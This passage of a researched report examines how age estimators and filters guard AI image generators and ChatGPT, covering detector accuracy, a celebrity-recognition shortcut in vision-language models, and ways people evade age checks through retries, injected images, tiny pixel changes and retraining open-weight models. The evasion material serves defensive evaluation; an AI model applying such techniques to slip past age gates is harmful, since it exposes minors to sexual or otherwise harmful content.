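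The wording of the question also affected accuracy. When Creţu and colleagues told LLaVA that a child is anyone under 18, real or fictional, its recall on CC3M fell from 87.9% to 84.2% and its wrong flags fell from 10.9% to 7.7%. These drops may be surprising, since the definition covers fictional children and teenagers under 18.

MiVOLO beats people on standard tests, but it caught only 59.1% of the children in LAION-Face. Letting it use the body made no difference, although bodies matter less in a collection chosen for its faces. Even cvut_003, which its developers had entered in NIST's programme, missed about a quarter of the children. Both wrongly flagged very few pictures, so a higher cut-off would probably have worked better for them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), a paper on detecting working children by camera, warns that benchmark results transfer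 poorly between sets of pictures and that accuracy collapses for adolescents.

The same kind of model can score almost perfectly on an easier test. Creţu and colleagues cite work by Caetano and colleagues that reported 99.0% recall for models like LLaVA. That test didn't count drawn children, and the only pictures of children it included had captions with words such as "children" or "family".

Even the harder test lacks the information an age gate most needs, because the CC3M labels record whether a picture shows a child but not the child's age or whether the child is drawn. The labels therefore can't be used to work out how many of the missed children looked 17, or how much recall fell on cartoons. A better body detector would help if most of the missed children were toddlers seen from behind, but misses among 17-year-olds would require more accurate age estimation.

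### What filtering the training pictures achieved

Creţu and colleagues then filtered both collections and trained image generators from scratch on what remained. They used LLaVA with the keyword search for both, because the most accurate combination for LAION-Face relied on paid services and would have cost about $23,400. The cheaper filter caught 87.3% of the children in LAION-Face. They estimate that it left about 519,000 pictures of children among 34 million there, and at least 9,800 among CC3M's 2.3 million.

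For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers tested the generators with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results. Filtering made such pictures only slightly harder to produce, and further training on pictures of children largely undid the effect. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers and none when it releases the model for download.

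Even a perfect detector would not make the released models safe. To simulate one, Creţu and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion that predated a certain Pokémon character, so it could not have been trained on images of it. The model couldn't draw the character from a description, but it could after some extra training. Glasses, which the researchers used as a stand-in, are a much simpler addition than the material the filter is meant to prevent, and the researchers did not test filtering together with other safeguards.

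Filtering also raised the average apparent age from about 7.5 years to about 15 among the pictures that raters accepted as showing a child with glasses. That may be a small gain in itself, but it brings apparent ages closer to 18, where age estimators make more of their mistakes. Filtering its training pictures may therefore make it harder for a company to check ages in its model's output.

The models also lost some harmless abilities. The one trained on filtered LAION-Face pictures had more trouble drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of its playground pictures had contained children. Both filtered models drew older-looking mothers. A filter with fewer wrong flags fixed that problem for LAION-Face but made playgrounds harder for the CC3M model, so better precision would not remove the side effects entirely. The researchers expect models trained on larger collections to have less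 trouble drawing such things, since more pictures of them would pass the filter, but they expect filtering to change how those things look whatever the collection's size.

### When a model recognises the face

*Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 34 models on eight standard datasets and reported a 43% lower average error for vision-language models than for specialised ones. But vision-language models sometimes recognise a face and answer from memory.

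Imgrund and colleagues call this the identity shortcut. They gave Gemma 3, an open model from Google, a photograph of the actor Will Smith at 32. The model estimated his age as 50, close to his age when its training data ended, and its estimate stayed the same after they covered the photograph with heavy noise. But noise moved its estimate for an unknown person from 25 to 60.

To measure the effect, the researchers compared each model with MiVOLO, which probably saw few celebrities in training:

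shortcut effect ≈ (average gap from MiVOLO on recognised faces) − (average gap on other faces)

For Gemma 3, the gap between the two estimators was 5.55 years on celebrities the model recognised and 4.39 years on a random sample from the same celebrity collection. Subtracting the second figure from the first removes the estimators' ordinary disagreement, so the remaining 1.16 years should come from recognition.

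The researchers also devised a correction. As a model reads a picture and a question, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. They averaged these for people the model knew and for people it didn't, and then pushed each new set of activations towards the "unknown" average:

new activations = old activations + 3 × (average for unknown people − average for known people)

The next table gives the shortcut effect and the average error (MAE) before and after the correction, all in years. AgeDB contains photographs of celebrities, and FG-Net contains photographs of 82 non-celebrities at different ages.

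| Model | Shortcut effect | Error on AgeDB | Error on FG-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.25 | 9.21 → 8.93 | 7.06 → 7.13 |
| QwenVL 2.5 | 0.41 | 8.94 → 7.78 | 9.03 → 7.02 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.16 | 8.48 → 8.01 | 8.36 → 6.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.07 | 13.52 → 10.72 | 8.80 → 7.17 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.27 | 6.50 → 6.73 | 5.23 → 5.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.45 | – | – |

Only the effects for Gemma 3 and Gemini 3 Flash clearly exceed the measurement uncertainty. The figure for Qwen 3.5 is harder to interpret. Imgrund and colleagues think that this model uses the shortcut on every celebrity picture, even of people it fails to identify, in which case the subtraction cancels the effect. That fits the model's large error on AgeDB, but it also means the measure can't distinguish between a model that always guesses from memory and one that never does.

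The effect is also uneven, which an average of about a year doesn't show. Most estimates may hardly change while a few are far off, like the 18-year error for Will Smith. For an age gate, the worrying case is an old photograph of someone who became famous as a child. If the model recognises a photograph of an actor at 12 and estimates its subject's age as 35 because the actor is now 35, it misses a minor by 23 years, more than any sensible buffer would cover. The researchers didn't test this case separately.

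People who aren't famous can also be affected when a model mistakes them for someone famous. Imgrund and colleagues collected about 200 images from a video platform after the models' training cutoff. Qwen 3.5 showed internal signs of the shortcut on 18% of them and Gemma 4 on 11%. Both rates were about 1% on FG-Net, so the risk seems to depend heavily on the pictures.

The correction reduced error by 10.8% on average, although two of the ten results got slightly worse. It did little for Gemma 4, the most accurate of the five models. Gemma 3 had the largest gain, 25% on FG-Net, yet it showed no sign of the shortcut on any FG-Net picture. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from something else, perhaps a general tendency in the model's estimates that the correction offsets. Telling the models to ignore identity didn't work. The correction needs access to a model's activations,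 so a company that uses another developer's closed model can't apply it.

Celebrity benchmarks can overstate or understate a model's accuracy, because the model may recognize the person and recall their age instead of estimating it from the photograph. A recalled age will be about right for recent photographs but will increase the error on old ones, which are common in AgeDB. Recognition also makes a model look more stable, because blur and noise that would shift its estimate for an ordinary person don't change its answer for a celebrity. An operator would learn more from photographs of people who are not famous, taken after the model's training ended.

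### What counts as correct for an invented person

A generated person has no true age, so a tester must choose another standard, and that choice can determine whether a result counts as a success or a failure. The three invented cases below use a cut-off of 18.

| Age in the prompt | Age viewers see | Software's estimate | Result judged by the prompt | Result judged by appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
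| 17 | 21 | 20 | Missed minor | Correctly passed |
| 25 | 16 | 17 | Wrongly flagged adult | Correctly flagged |
| 17 | 16 | 20 | Missed minor | Missed minor |

The prompt is the cheapest standard, since it comes with every picture, but many prompts give no age.

According to Kireev and colleagues, many jurisdictions include apparent age in their definition of CSAM, and the EU's definition covers anyone "appearing to be a child". Some countries, including the UK, ban such AI-generated material whether or not it relates to a real child. US federal wording refers to a person under 18, which fits a real victim better than an invented one. Creţu and colleagues note that the legal status of some AI-generated material is still debated.

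Where the legal test is how old someone appears, human judgement is the natural standard. An estimator trained on birth dates predicts actual age, which is slightly different. But the phrase "appearing to be a child" leaves open whose impression counts and how sure that person must be. Creţu and colleagues asked raters to judge, on a seven-point scale of confidence, whether generated pictures showed a child with glasses, and the raters did not always agree. A tester could use a panel and report how often the software passes figures that most of the panel, or as few as a fifth of it, take for minors. The one-fifth threshold would suit an operator who considers a missed minor much worse than a refusal.

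### Estimators tested on generated faces

Few published studies test age estimators on generated faces, and most of them compare the estimate with the age requested in the prompt. Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* They wrote 12,960 prompts for a realistic selfie, covering 212 nationalities, both sexes and 30 ages from 10 to 78, and sent each one to three generators. They then ran MiVOLO and JAM, a proprietary estimator, on the pictures. The table shows the average gap between the requested and estimated ages, in years.

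| Generator | MiVOLO | JAM |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Epic Realism | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Flux.1-dev | 5.3 | 4.7 |

These gaps look much like errors on photographs, but they mix two things:

estimate − requested age = (estimate − apparent age) + (apparent age − requested age)

The estimator causes the error in the first bracket, and the generator causes the error in the second. These errors can cancel out. If a generator is asked for a 17-year-old and draws someone who looks 21, and the estimator guesses four years too low, the test records no error.

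For requested ages of 10 to 19, the average gap between the requested age and JAM's estimate was 1.9 years with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 4.8 years with Flux. The estimator was the same, so the generators must account for most of that difference, either by drawing the wrong age or by drawing faces that are harder to read. With Flux, JAM's estimates for this age group also correlated strongly with the requested ages (0.83, where 1 would be perfect). This points more to Flux consistently drawing teenagers at the wrong age than to random error in JAM's estimates.

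JAM estimated 3% to 5% of the faces generated by Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 to be more than 11 years above the requested age, and 2% to 3% to be more than 11 years below it. A picture requested as a 14-year-old and estimated at over 25 would pass even a generous buffer threshold. However, Novikov and colleagues found that such mismatches often involved older faces, and they don't report how many pictures of requested 16- and 17-year-olds were estimated to be 18 or older. The generators they tested are also nearly two years old or older, and newer ones may follow a requested age better.

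A later study gives a reason to doubt that the prompt is a fair standard near 18. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of people eight open generators tend to draw. The researchers sorted the faces with FairFace, a classifier that puts people into age bands, and checked it by prompting the generators for boys and girls, teenagers, young adults, and middle-aged and old people. FairFace's mistakes stayed within neighbouring bands, which was good enough for the researchers' purpose. But the bands on either side of 20 are 10–19 and 20–39, so a mistake of one band can classify a minor as an adult.

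When Wei and colleagues inspected the pictures, they often couldn't tell faces requested as teenagers from those requested as young adults. They attribute this to the generators rather than the classifier. If they are right, no estimator could recover the requested age from such a face, and scoring estimators against the prompt would count unavoidable misses as software errors. Treating the 10–19 band as "minor" would also be a mistake, because it includes adults of 18 and 19.

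The same study suggests that wrong flags could be common on generated pictures. When asked for a person with no age given, six of the eight generators drew someone in the 20–39 band more than 80% of the time. Figures who looked to be in their early twenties would fall below a cut-off of 25, but the band is too wide to show how many did.

An operator can easily apply a separate rule to generated faces in pictures its own model has just made, but not in uploads. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research from two Australian universities in which even people with exceptional face-recognition skills mistook generated faces for real ones. A human reviewer may therefore apply the wrong standard to an upload without knowing it.

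Generated faces could also help to train estimators, since photographs of teenagers with known birth dates are scarce. *When Synthetic Faces Fail* (2026) tested this with 29,850 faces made by 199 versions of a generator, each trained for one age and sex. As the title implies, the approach had limits. An estimator trained this way could learn the generator's mistakes, because the ages requested from the generator would be treated as the correct answers.

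### Drawings, 3D characters and adults made to look younger

Many age estimators never assess cartoons because a face detector rejects them first. The detector that Wei and colleagues used rejected cartoon-like pictures, so the study excluded them. It also failed on realistic people who covered their faces, and rejected 29% of one generator's pictures of frightened people for this reason. An age gate that treats "no face found" as "no minor" would let all of these pictures through.

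When an estimator finds a drawn face, its training on photographs may not help much. Kireev and colleagues cite a study by Szasz and colleagues of 980 illustrations from children's books, in which estimators trained on human faces did poorly. Artists don't follow the proportions that software learns from photographs, and may give a grown woman large eyes and a small chin as a matter of style.

*Perceiving Age Beyond Reality* (Xavier, Araujo and colleagues, 2026) tested four phone apps on photographs, faces generated with OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and video-game-style 3D characters made with MetaHuman. The average errors were 4.8 years for ordinary photographs, 6.0 for generated faces, 7.9 for photographs of celebrities and just over 9 for the 3D characters. The researchers suggest that errors were smaller for generated faces than for celebrity photographs because the generated images lack blur and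 awkward lighting.

Those figures are approximate because Xavier and colleagues made characters aged "20–30" or "60–70" and measured error from the middle of the range. An app that correctly put a face at 21 would therefore be recorded as four years off. If the faces were spread evenly over the range, a perfect estimator would still have an average error of 2.5 years. The 54 generated pictures also came from only six basic requests, repeated with different skin tones.

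The gap between 3D characters and photographs is still large enough to be believable, and CLIP had trouble with the characters too. It correctly classified 96% of the generated faces and 83% of the photographs as young or old, but only 24% of the 3D characters. That is worse than random guessing, which suggests that something in the rendering misled the model or that the test was poorly suited to it.

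Xavier and colleagues also asked 112 people to place the 3D and generated figures in ten-year age bands. For the young generated faces, 64% of answers were in the 20–29 band, compared with 40% for the original young 3D characters and 32% for copies with altered skin tones. The researchers conclude that people did better than the apps, but the comparison is weak because the people and the apps were given different tasks. The 3D results are a reason for caution about game-like characters in general, but because the study included no teenagers, they can't show how often software would take a 16-year-old character for an adult.

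An adult edited to look younger has a true age that no longer matches the picture. For example, a film-maker might upload a photograph of a 30-year-old actor and ask for a version of him at 14. If the estimator puts the result at 14, the flag is wrong by the actor's actual age but right by his appearance. A rule based on appearance would treat him as a child, which makes sense for a sexual edit but is a nuisance for an ordinary flashback scene.

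There is even less evidence on edited faces. *Synthetic Face Ageing* (2024) changed the apparent age of faces to improve face recognition, and compared the intended ages with the output of two estimators. It notes that many ageing tools already use an age estimator to steer the edit towards the target age. Agreement with another estimator is then a weak check, because both may respond to the same cues, such as smooth skin, while a human viewer still sees an adult. A useful test for an age gate would show edited faces of adults to both people and software, and count how often one judges a face to be under 18 and the other does not.

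## Deliberate evasion

The people in NIST's photographs were applying to immigrate, crossing a border or under arrest, and few of them had a reason to look older. Someone who wants to be misjudged chooses what the software sees, can often try again, and needs to succeed only once. An operator can learn little about such people from the average error, because they are looking for exceptions to it.

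### Repeated attempts

Suppose software wrongly passes a person with probability r on each attempt, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one wrong pass in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)^n

With an r of 5%, the chance grows quickly.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one wrong pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 24 | 71% |

A test that gives each person one attempt would measure only the 5% error rate. To keep the chance of at least one error at 5% over five attempts, the software's error rate on each attempt would have to be about 1%.

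Real attempts aren't independent, since software tends to repeat its mistakes about the same face. If the 5% came from the software always misjudging one person in 20 and never the other 19, retries would change nothing. The formula therefore tends to overstate the risk from people who repeat the same check, but it can understate the risk from people who change something each time and learn from the result. They learn less if the service shows only a pass or a fail instead of the estimated age.

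Repeated attempts at age checks have been a large-scale problem in Australia, which has required social media platforms since December 2025 to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from the online safety regulator eSafety, reports that some platforms allowed a double-digit number of attempts at the same age check, although good practice is no more than five. In May 2026 eSafety's head, Julie Inman Grant, said that one platform had been allowing users an average of 24 face checks a day but had stopped, according to FBC News.

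In the example above, a limit of five attempts instead of 24 cuts the chance of a wrong pass from 71% to 23%. But if the limit resets every morning, a patient user can still make 24 attempts in five days. eSafety found a similar weakness at sign-up, where some platforms imposed a block of only a few hours on people who had entered an under-16 birth date, so they could come back the next day and enter an earlier one.

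A limit also doesn't prevent an error that the software makes every time. In one of eSafety's illustrative cases, a 15-year-old called Jo passes a facial age check. Jo's father reports the account, the platform asks for another check, and Jo picks the same method and passes again. eSafety advises platforms that have reason to doubt a user's age to require a second, more robust method, such as a bank or ID check. This seems right, because a bank record can also be wrong but is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as a face estimate.

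Retrying age checks probably doesn't explain most of the accounts that Australian children kept. Among surveyed parents whose child still had an account, 66.8% said the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age.

### What people can change

People can try to change how old they look. A liveness test doesn't catch this, because the camera is pointing at a living person. The operator has to rely on a buffer threshold, or on a second check that doesn't use the face.

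People can also substitute another image for a live view of themselves, either by showing something to the camera (a presentation attack) or by feeding image data into the system in place of the camera's recording (an injection attack). They can also alter a picture's pixels slightly. Imgrund and colleagues found in May 2026 that changes too small to see made every model they tested unreliable.

Substituting another person's face is a greater threat to an age check than to an identity check. A bank that opens accounts online compares the customer's selfie with the photograph on a document, so an impostor has to resemble a particular person. An age check makes no such comparison, as Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem* points out, so any face that looks old enough will pass. The liveness test therefore has to stop attacks that face matching might have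 caught. Even a perfect liveness test shows only that a living person is present, and that person may not be the account holder.

### Liveness checks

NIST's age tables don't cover deliberate evasion. In the 2025 slides, Hanaoka says liveness and attack detection are outside the scope of the age test, but adds that a deployed system usually needs attack detection coupled to the estimator. A company that quotes a low miss rate from NIST has shown that its age estimator works, but not that its selfie check can detect attacks.

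Some age estimators have no built-in attack detection. Age Assurance Technology Trial's *RigrAI* (2025), a report from a trial funded by the Australian government, describes one that takes images from the customer, who has to add attack detection if needed. By contrast, Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Persona* (2025) lists both liveness and presentation attack detection. Persona runs ChatGPT's selfie checks.

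Active liveness checks ask the user to blink or turn their head, while passive checks only analyse images. Both kinds can accept an attack or refuse a live person. The US Department of Homeland Security had six active and 12 passive systems tested for both errors, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* summarises the findings. Eight of the passive systems met the department's minimum standard for accepting live people, but only one met its standard for stopping attacks. Three of the active systems met the standard for attacks, and two met the standard for live people.

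The department didn't name the systems, but two can be identified from their companies' announcements. The table shows those two and an unnamed active system that let no attacks through.

| System | Attacks accepted | Live people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Unnamed (active) | 0% | about 6% |

These are among the best results, and companies with poor results had no reason to identify themselves. An operator can't assume that a product advertised as including "liveness detection" achieves a rate close to 1.7%. The figures are also per attempt, so the overall rate here also gets worse with retries.

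Ordinary conditions make it harder to recognise live people. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 paid volunteers, taken with three models of phone. The vendors had set their systems to refuse 1% of live people. A system met the researchers' benchmark if it refused less than 3% on the phone where its refusal rate was highest. The last column gives a statistical model's prediction for a typical system.

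| How the volunteers took the picture | Systems that met the benchmark | Predicted share of live people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding them | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Similar light, with an app guiding them | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff guiding them | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

The middle row is closest to how people take a selfie for an age check, and more than half the systems failed there. One system refused nobody in office light but refused 66% of people in low light with one of the phones. The low light was at most 20 lux, compared with more than 600 in the office, though someone using a phone in bed may well be in a room that dark. Howard and colleagues measured only refusals of live people, so their results don't show whether the systems that worked in low light also stopped attacks.

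An adult who fails the liveness check is in much the same position as a wrongly flagged adult, even if the age estimate would have been correct. This is the best argument for allowing some retries. Five should be plenty if a blurred frame caused the failure. If the phone or the lighting caused it, the user may fail all five and will need another way to prove their age.

### Detecting injected images

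Carta (2025) writes in *Injection attack* that good liveness checks now easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, so an attacker has more to gain by bypassing the camera. Carta divides the defences against this into two groups. One protects the route by which images arrive, for example by checking that the camera and the session are genuine. The other looks for signs of replay or manipulation in the images, or adds something unpredictable to the procedure that a prepared video won't match.

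Testing for injection attacks is newer than testing for presentation attacks. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 covers only presentation attacks, which are made in front of the camera. The European standards body CEN partly filled this gap in November 2024 with the specification CEN/TS 18099. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN, 2024) describes the specification as provisional and initially valid for three years. Under it, a laboratory tries to get past the system, checks whether it can repeat any successful attack, and rates the attack by a set method. Its three levels, Basic, Substantial and High, differ in the number of attacks and days of testing.

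Ingenium's *FaceTec 3D FaceScan Level 2 IAD (CEN High) evaluation* (2025) records a pass at the highest of these. Ingenium, an accredited British laboratory, spent 20 days actively testing FaceTec's face-scanning product with 15 types of injected material, and none succeeded. Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4* reports that the same laboratory evaluated a competitor, iProov, for 40 days, also without a successful attack.

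These are strong results against the attacks Ingenium tried. They apply to particular versions of the products, and in FaceTec's case to one model of phone. Carta, who edited the specification and runs a testing laboratory, warns that no system is invulnerable.

A system can also earn the "High" label while turning away many honest users. The laboratory has to run at least 300 genuine transactions, and the system may refuse up to 15% of them, or 45 of 300. Ingenium states that FaceTec met this requirement but doesn't give its rate. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*, a company information sheet, gives a rate of 1.3%. If that came from the minimum of 300 transactions, it would mean four refusals, and the true rate could be above 3%.

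None of these certificates covers the accuracy of age estimation. Unissey, which sells both injection attack detection and age estimation software, earned certification for the former at the Substantial level, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification*. Its age estimation algorithm failed to flag nearly a fifth of 17-year-olds in NIST's 2024 test, and a 17-year-old estimated to be 26 can pass an age check without an injection attack.

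ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* is a working draft of an international successor to the European specification. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the new standard should appear in 2027 and that the testing company iBeta began offering injection tests in June 2026. The standard will probably score attacks by how hard they are to detect and block, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Such scores would make it easier to distinguish products that stop sophisticated attacks from those that stop only crude ones.

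The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* reports that most systems in the Australian trial had presentation attack detection in line with the older standard but had only begun to prepare for injection attacks. The most useful figure for an operator would come from a test of the whole process, in which minors try to pass and the laboratory counts how many succeed within the permitted number of attempts. Separate certificates for age accuracy, liveness and injection can't be combined into that figure, because someone who fails one way can try another.

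### Uploaded pictures

Almost none of these defences work for a picture that a user uploads to an image generator. The person in it may be somewhere else, or the picture may be decades old, so the service can't ask them to turn their head. A liveness test would reject every upload because it is designed to reject photographs of faces. If the service accepted only unedited files from a genuine camera, it would also refuse scanned prints and pictures that people have cropped or brightened.

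An upload check has to estimate age from an image that the user chose and may have edited. Tiny pixel changes are therefore a bigger concern than in a selfie app, where the provider's software captures the image and the user can't edit it if injection detection works.

After refusing a picture, the operator could recognise close copies and apply the same decision to them. It could also use the lowest age estimate from all the versions instead of the latest. Either rule makes retries less useful, but the second makes adults more likely to be mistaken for minors, because each harmless re-crop gives the software another chance to underestimate their age. Recognising the same person in a different photograph would also limit retries with new pictures, but it would require identifying people.

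Reviewing repeated attempts may be more useful than re-estimating age. A human reviewer is unlikely to be able to tell whether someone in a photograph is 17 or 19. But if an account has submitted versions of the same refused picture eight times, each with a sexual request, the reviewer has good evidence that the user wants sexual content, whatever the age of the person pictured. A user who tries a family photograph twice and gives up has given no such evidence. The service can slow down or suspend the first account and leave the second alone.

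Companies should also account for repeated attempts when they report their results. OpenAI's catch rates for ChatGPT Images count violating images, so they don't show what share of determined users eventually got one. Companies could measure this by reporting the share of users who succeed within a fixed number of attempts.

### Open-weight models

All of these controls work only if a company runs the model. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model on their own computer. Any age check shipped with it is separate software that the user can choose not to run. No company sees the user's attempts, so none can limit or review them.

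Better age estimation can't prevent this kind of evasion, because users can leave out a perfect estimator as easily as a poor one. Changing the model hasn't prevented it either, as Creţu and colleagues found when they removed pictures of children from the training data. A bundled check still helps people who leave it on, because it can stop the model from producing content they didn't ask for. But a developer would struggle to show that a check users can remove is an adequate safeguard under the EU's new rules.

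Age estimation can still work where someone other than the user controls part of the process. A website that runs an open model on its own servers can check uploads and generated images, as OpenAI does, and a social network can check what people post. Neither can check an image that someone makes on their own computer and never shares. If they do share it, a check at that point can limit its spread but comes too late to prevent its creation.

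## When the age being estimated is the user's

ChatGPT usually estimates a user's age from account data and behaviour, and normally uses a picture only when the user challenges the result. Face estimation therefore decides relatively few cases, but it can override the behavioural prediction, and its errors may last longer.

### How ChatGPT sorts its users

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. The process now works like this:

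1. The user gives an age at sign-up. Anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 goes into the teen version, which since August has been called ChatGPT for Teens.
2. For other accounts, a model predicts whether the user is under 18. Besides the account's age and hours of activity, OpenAI lists the general topics of conversation among its signals. If the company isn't confident or lacks information, it defaults to the teen version.
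3. The prediction can change. An account that has had the adult version for months may move to the teen one, in which case the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.
4. An adult can then appeal through Persona with a selfie, an ID or both.
5. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account.

A user who accepts the teen version can keep using it without showing a face or a document, although some accounts may get a separate notice requiring verification. In January OpenAI promised that wrongly flagged adults would always have a fast way to confirm their age. But according to its current help page, adults can verify at any time if a new prediction moved them out of the adult version, while for everyone else availability varies by account.

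### What the teen version changes

The teen version limits graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, risky viral challenges, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming. It also restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play. OpenAI shows no ads in teen accounts. In August, the company added break reminders, warnings about uploading sensitive images, and prompts that steer homework requests towards a tutoring mode (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

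How much a minor loses by being mistaken for an adult depends on how well these protections work. Common Sense Media, a US group that rates technology for families, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role play, but that the parental alerts seldom worked. More than a dozen new teen accounts triggered no alerts during conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

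OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That reply concerns the alerts, not age prediction. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

### How many minors does it miss?

OpenAI conceded when it announced its plans in 2025 that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. It has since described the signals it uses and the protections it applies, but not how often its predictions are wrong. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 2026, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media points out that OpenAI had not published either error rate. The company has added evaluations for under-18s to its system cards, but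 these test how its models respond to teenagers, not whether the right users get the teen version.

The one widely quoted figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that OpenAI's system had at one point misidentified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. NDTV, also citing the Journal, says this was during testing. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The figure is a second-hand report about an earlier version, so it shouldn't be taken as the system's current error rate.

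Even as a test result, 12% is hard to interpret without knowing who the minors were. If 80% of them had given their real age and the system identified all of those, an overall miss rate of 12% would mean that the system missed 60% of the minors who had lied (12% ÷ 20%). The miss rate among minors who register as adults matters most, because they are the ones the prediction is supposed to find.

Testers from Common Sense Media registered several ChatGPT accounts with an age of 19, then used them as a young adolescent might. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They asked about locker combinations, starting puberty, summer camps and middle-school homework, and in some chats they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

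If the system missed 12% of such users independently, the chance of missing even three in a row would be about 0.2%. So the result suggests that either the miss rate is much higher for people who register as adults, or the test accounts differed from those of real teenagers. The second explanation is quite possible, because the testers were playing roles and a week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns of use. The test shows that a stated age of 13 didn't trigger a switch within that week, but it can't give an error rate.

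*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an earlier audit, found a similar gap between recognising a child and acting on it. It covers 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. When prompts contained explicit signs of the user's age, the chatbots estimated it with 93% to 99% accuracy, yet none blocked users they had identified as children. The researchers collected their data in December 2025 and January 2026, so most or all of it probably predates ChatGPT's age prediction. But Common Sense Media's result suggests the gap persisted. The text model can infer that a user is 13 without the account's age category changing.

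### Adults in the teen version

Before the January launch, OpenAI's tests of age prediction placed some adults, including paying subscribers, in the teen version of ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that several objected to providing a selfie or an ID to correct the system's mistake. The article suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage topics may prompt wrong flags. It gives no counts, so the complaints show that adults are misclassified but not how often.

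ChatGPT has so many adult users that even a low error rate would affect millions of them. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to Common Sense Media, and NDTV cites an internal estimate of about 100 million weekly users under 18. The next table assumes 100 million minors, 900 million adults, and a system that misclassifies 12% of minors as adults. The error rates for adults are hypothetical.

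| Adults wrongly flagged | Number of adults | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 66% |
| 10% | 90 million | 49% |

At the 10% rate, just over half of the people flagged would be adults. OpenAI's policy of defaulting to the teen version in doubtful cases raises the rate, and the appeal is supposed to make that tolerable.

### When a selfie decides

Persona estimates a user's age from their face when it has only a selfie. If it also has an ID, it checks the date of birth instead and compares the selfie with the ID photo. OpenAI also lets people who can't take a selfie use an ID instead, but doesn't explain how Persona then confirms that the ID is theirs.

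A minor can end up with the adult version in two ways: the behavioural model misses them, or it flags them and they win the appeal. If m is the share missed by the behavioural model, a the share of flagged minors who appeal and s the share of those who pass the selfie check, then

share of minors treated as adults = m + (1 − m) × a × s

Suppose the behavioural model misses 12% of 17-year-olds and a quarter of the rest appeal with a selfie. Using the pass rates for people who have just turned 17 from the earlier worked example, a buffered cut-off of 25 lets 1.7% of those who appeal pass (s = 1.7%), which raises the total share missed from 12% to 12.4%. A cut-off at the legal age of 18 lets 40% pass and raises the total to 20.8%. The error added by the selfie therefore depends heavily on the cut-off in this example, and OpenAI doesn't state which cut-off Persona uses.

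An error in the selfie check can also last longer than one by the behavioural model. If the model mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, a later prediction can correct the error. But OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they pass verification, so a 15-year-old who passes the selfie check may keep the adult version until they turn 18.

Adults in their late teens and early twenties have the opposite problem. They are more likely than older adults to ask about coursework, which may look like teenage behaviour. A cautious selfie check will also often refuse them. In the earlier example, a cut-off of 25 stopped 86% of people who had just turned 21. A selfie is therefore a poor remedy for them, and they need the option of showing ID.

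### The shelved adult mode

These errors would be more serious if the adult version allowed sexual content. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica. The planned "adult mode" would have covered text but not explicit images, audio or video. According to Engadget, all eight members of OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI warned against it, partly because minors would almost certainly gain access.

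If the 12% miss rate had applied to all 100 million young users, about 12 million minors would have been classed as adults. Not all of them would have looked for erotica, so fewer would have been exposed to it, though the number could still have been in the millions.

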